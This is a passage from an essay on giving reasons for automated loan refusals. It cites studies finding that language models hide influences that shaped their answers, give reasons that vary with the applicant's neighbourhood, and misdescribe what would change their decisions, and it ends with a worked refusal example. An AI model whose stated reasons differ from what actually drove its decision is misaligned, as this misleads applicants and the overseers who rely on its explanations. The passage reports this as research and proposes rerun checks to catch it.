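A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, and a model may mention a hint without saying that it followed the hint. Still, a lender that sent applicants only the model's final answer would often leave out an influence that appears in the working text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserting reasoning into the working text reliably changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning when they explained those answers.

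These experiments planted artificial influences, mostly in exam questions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied something much closer to a credit notice. They gave four language models 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each model saw every application twice, once with its real neighbourhood, which had many minority residents, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income. The applicant's finances were the same both times.

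Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a mostly Hispanic area of New York, it chose "Other" as the reason 51.3% of the time with the real neighbourhood and 7.7% with the White one. Another model cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history. Reminding the models of the law against discrimination made the disparity in "Other" more common. The models were small, and the applications lacked much of what a real lender would know, so larger models with complete files may do better.

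There is some evidence that larger models explain themselves more accurately. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models what change to the input would have altered their decision, and found that the models' later decisions often disagreed with their answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were much more likely to propose a change that reversed the decision.

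A lender can test the model's explanation by making the proposed change and running the decision again, in a fresh session so that the earlier answer doesn't influence the new one. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a similar test on models that said they had rejected an option because its description lacked some fact. Supplying the fact changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did in some comparisons but not in others. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the description already contained the fact.

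*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of experiment. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. The researchers also trained models to predict how such edits would change a model's behaviour, and models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same evidence. This suggests that a lender should rely on experiments and not assume that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can.

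A module log is true but contains little detail. A language model can supply more, but its account may be false, so the safest way to use one is to have it put measured facts into plain words. The lender would give it the log, the considerations and the results of the reruns, then check that every reason in the letter matches one of them.

### One refusal, from one sentence to a full account

Suppose a self-employed woman applies for a loan. Stage one of the lender's system scores every application. It approves those that score 700 or more, refuses those below 600, and sends the rest to stage two, an "affordability check". Stage two awards points for four factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 100 points. The table starts with the module report and adds one item at a time.

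| Addition | What the lender tells her | What she can now contest |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Stage two refused you." | Almost nothing, unless she knows that stage two should not have handled her application |
| The router's rule and inputs | "Stage one gave you 660, mainly because your oldest account is two years old. Scores from 600 to 699 go to stage two." | The age of the account, and whether the lender followed its own rule |
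| The considerations | "Stage two gave you 88 points. Compared with people who just reached 100, you lost 16 for debt payments of €900 a month and 7 for time in your current work. You gained 8 for your repayment record and 3 for savings." | The figure of €900, and whether time in her current work should matter |
| What would have changed the outcome | "With debt payments of €650 a month, we would have approved you." | The refusal itself, if she can show that her payments are no higher than that |
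| The priority and who set it | "Our credit committee set the pass mark at 100 to keep defaults below 3%. At 85 we would have approved you, but we would expect defaults of 4%." | The committee's balance between refusing good customers and making bad loans |
| Evidence for the label | "We tested the affordability check on 5,000 past loans, 40 of them to self-employed people." | Whether 40 cases are enough to trust the check for someone like her |

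Suppose the €900 includes €250 a month for a car loan that she paid off in September. She can't discover this mistake until the lender tells her the considerations. Even then, she might think that her short time in her current work would get her application refused anyway. The counterfactual shows that correcting the mistake is enough, since it brings her payments down to €650. It also shows that making up the 7 points for time in her work would not be enough, since it would leave her at 95.

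She probably can't persuade the committee to change its pass mark, but a regulator or a consumer group might. They could ask, for example, why the committee chose 3% and whether the refusals fall mainly on self-employed people.

### The case against saying more

Producing these statements costs money. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, fully investigating one behaviour took 5 to 15 tests and cost about $1–2 in fees, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. That is little compared with the size of a loan, but a lot for a company that makes millions of minor decisions a day. Extra runs of a points system like stage two cost almost nothing, and the lender can write the statements about its priorities and tests once and send them to everyone.

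The account in the table doesn't include the lender's formula, which the lender may want to protect as a trade secret. A rival could reconstruct parts of the formula from thousands of such letters, but that is a better argument against publishing every letter than against sending one to the person it concerns. If settling a dispute requires more detail, the lender can show it to a court in confidence, as EU law already allows.

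Whether reasons help people game the system depends on the reasons. Someone who pays off debts to pass the affordability check becomes better able to repay. An applicant who learns that the system favours applications sent in the morning can game it by applying earlier, but a lender would struggle to defend that rule anyway. Gaming is a much stronger objection to giving reasons in fraud detection, where explaining which inconsistency triggered a check may help the next fraudster. An authority might keep the trigger confidential while it investigates, and give its reasons when it refuses the claim.

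Making a module explainable can reduce its accuracy, but some methods reduce it less than others. Splitting the reward by type leaves the agent's overall goal unchanged, and in the grid world of Juozapaitis and colleagues the resulting agent learned the best possible policy. The split also helped them find an error in another agent, which predicted large positive values for rewards that could only be negative. A tree short enough to read is more likely to miss useful patterns, and the most faithful image network also lost some accuracy. A lender should measure the loss of accuracy before citing it as a reason not to make a module explainable.

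The full account may also be more than the applicant can use. Her advantages in stage two add up to 11 points, so the 16 points for debt payments outweigh them even without the other shortfall. The letter could therefore be two sentences long: "We refused you mainly because of debt payments of €900 a month. With payments of €650, we would have approved you." The lender could keep the rest on file for her, her adviser or a court. It would still have to check the short version against its reruns, because a short list of reasons can omit the one that would have helped the applicant most, as the example from Shanklin and colleagues shows.
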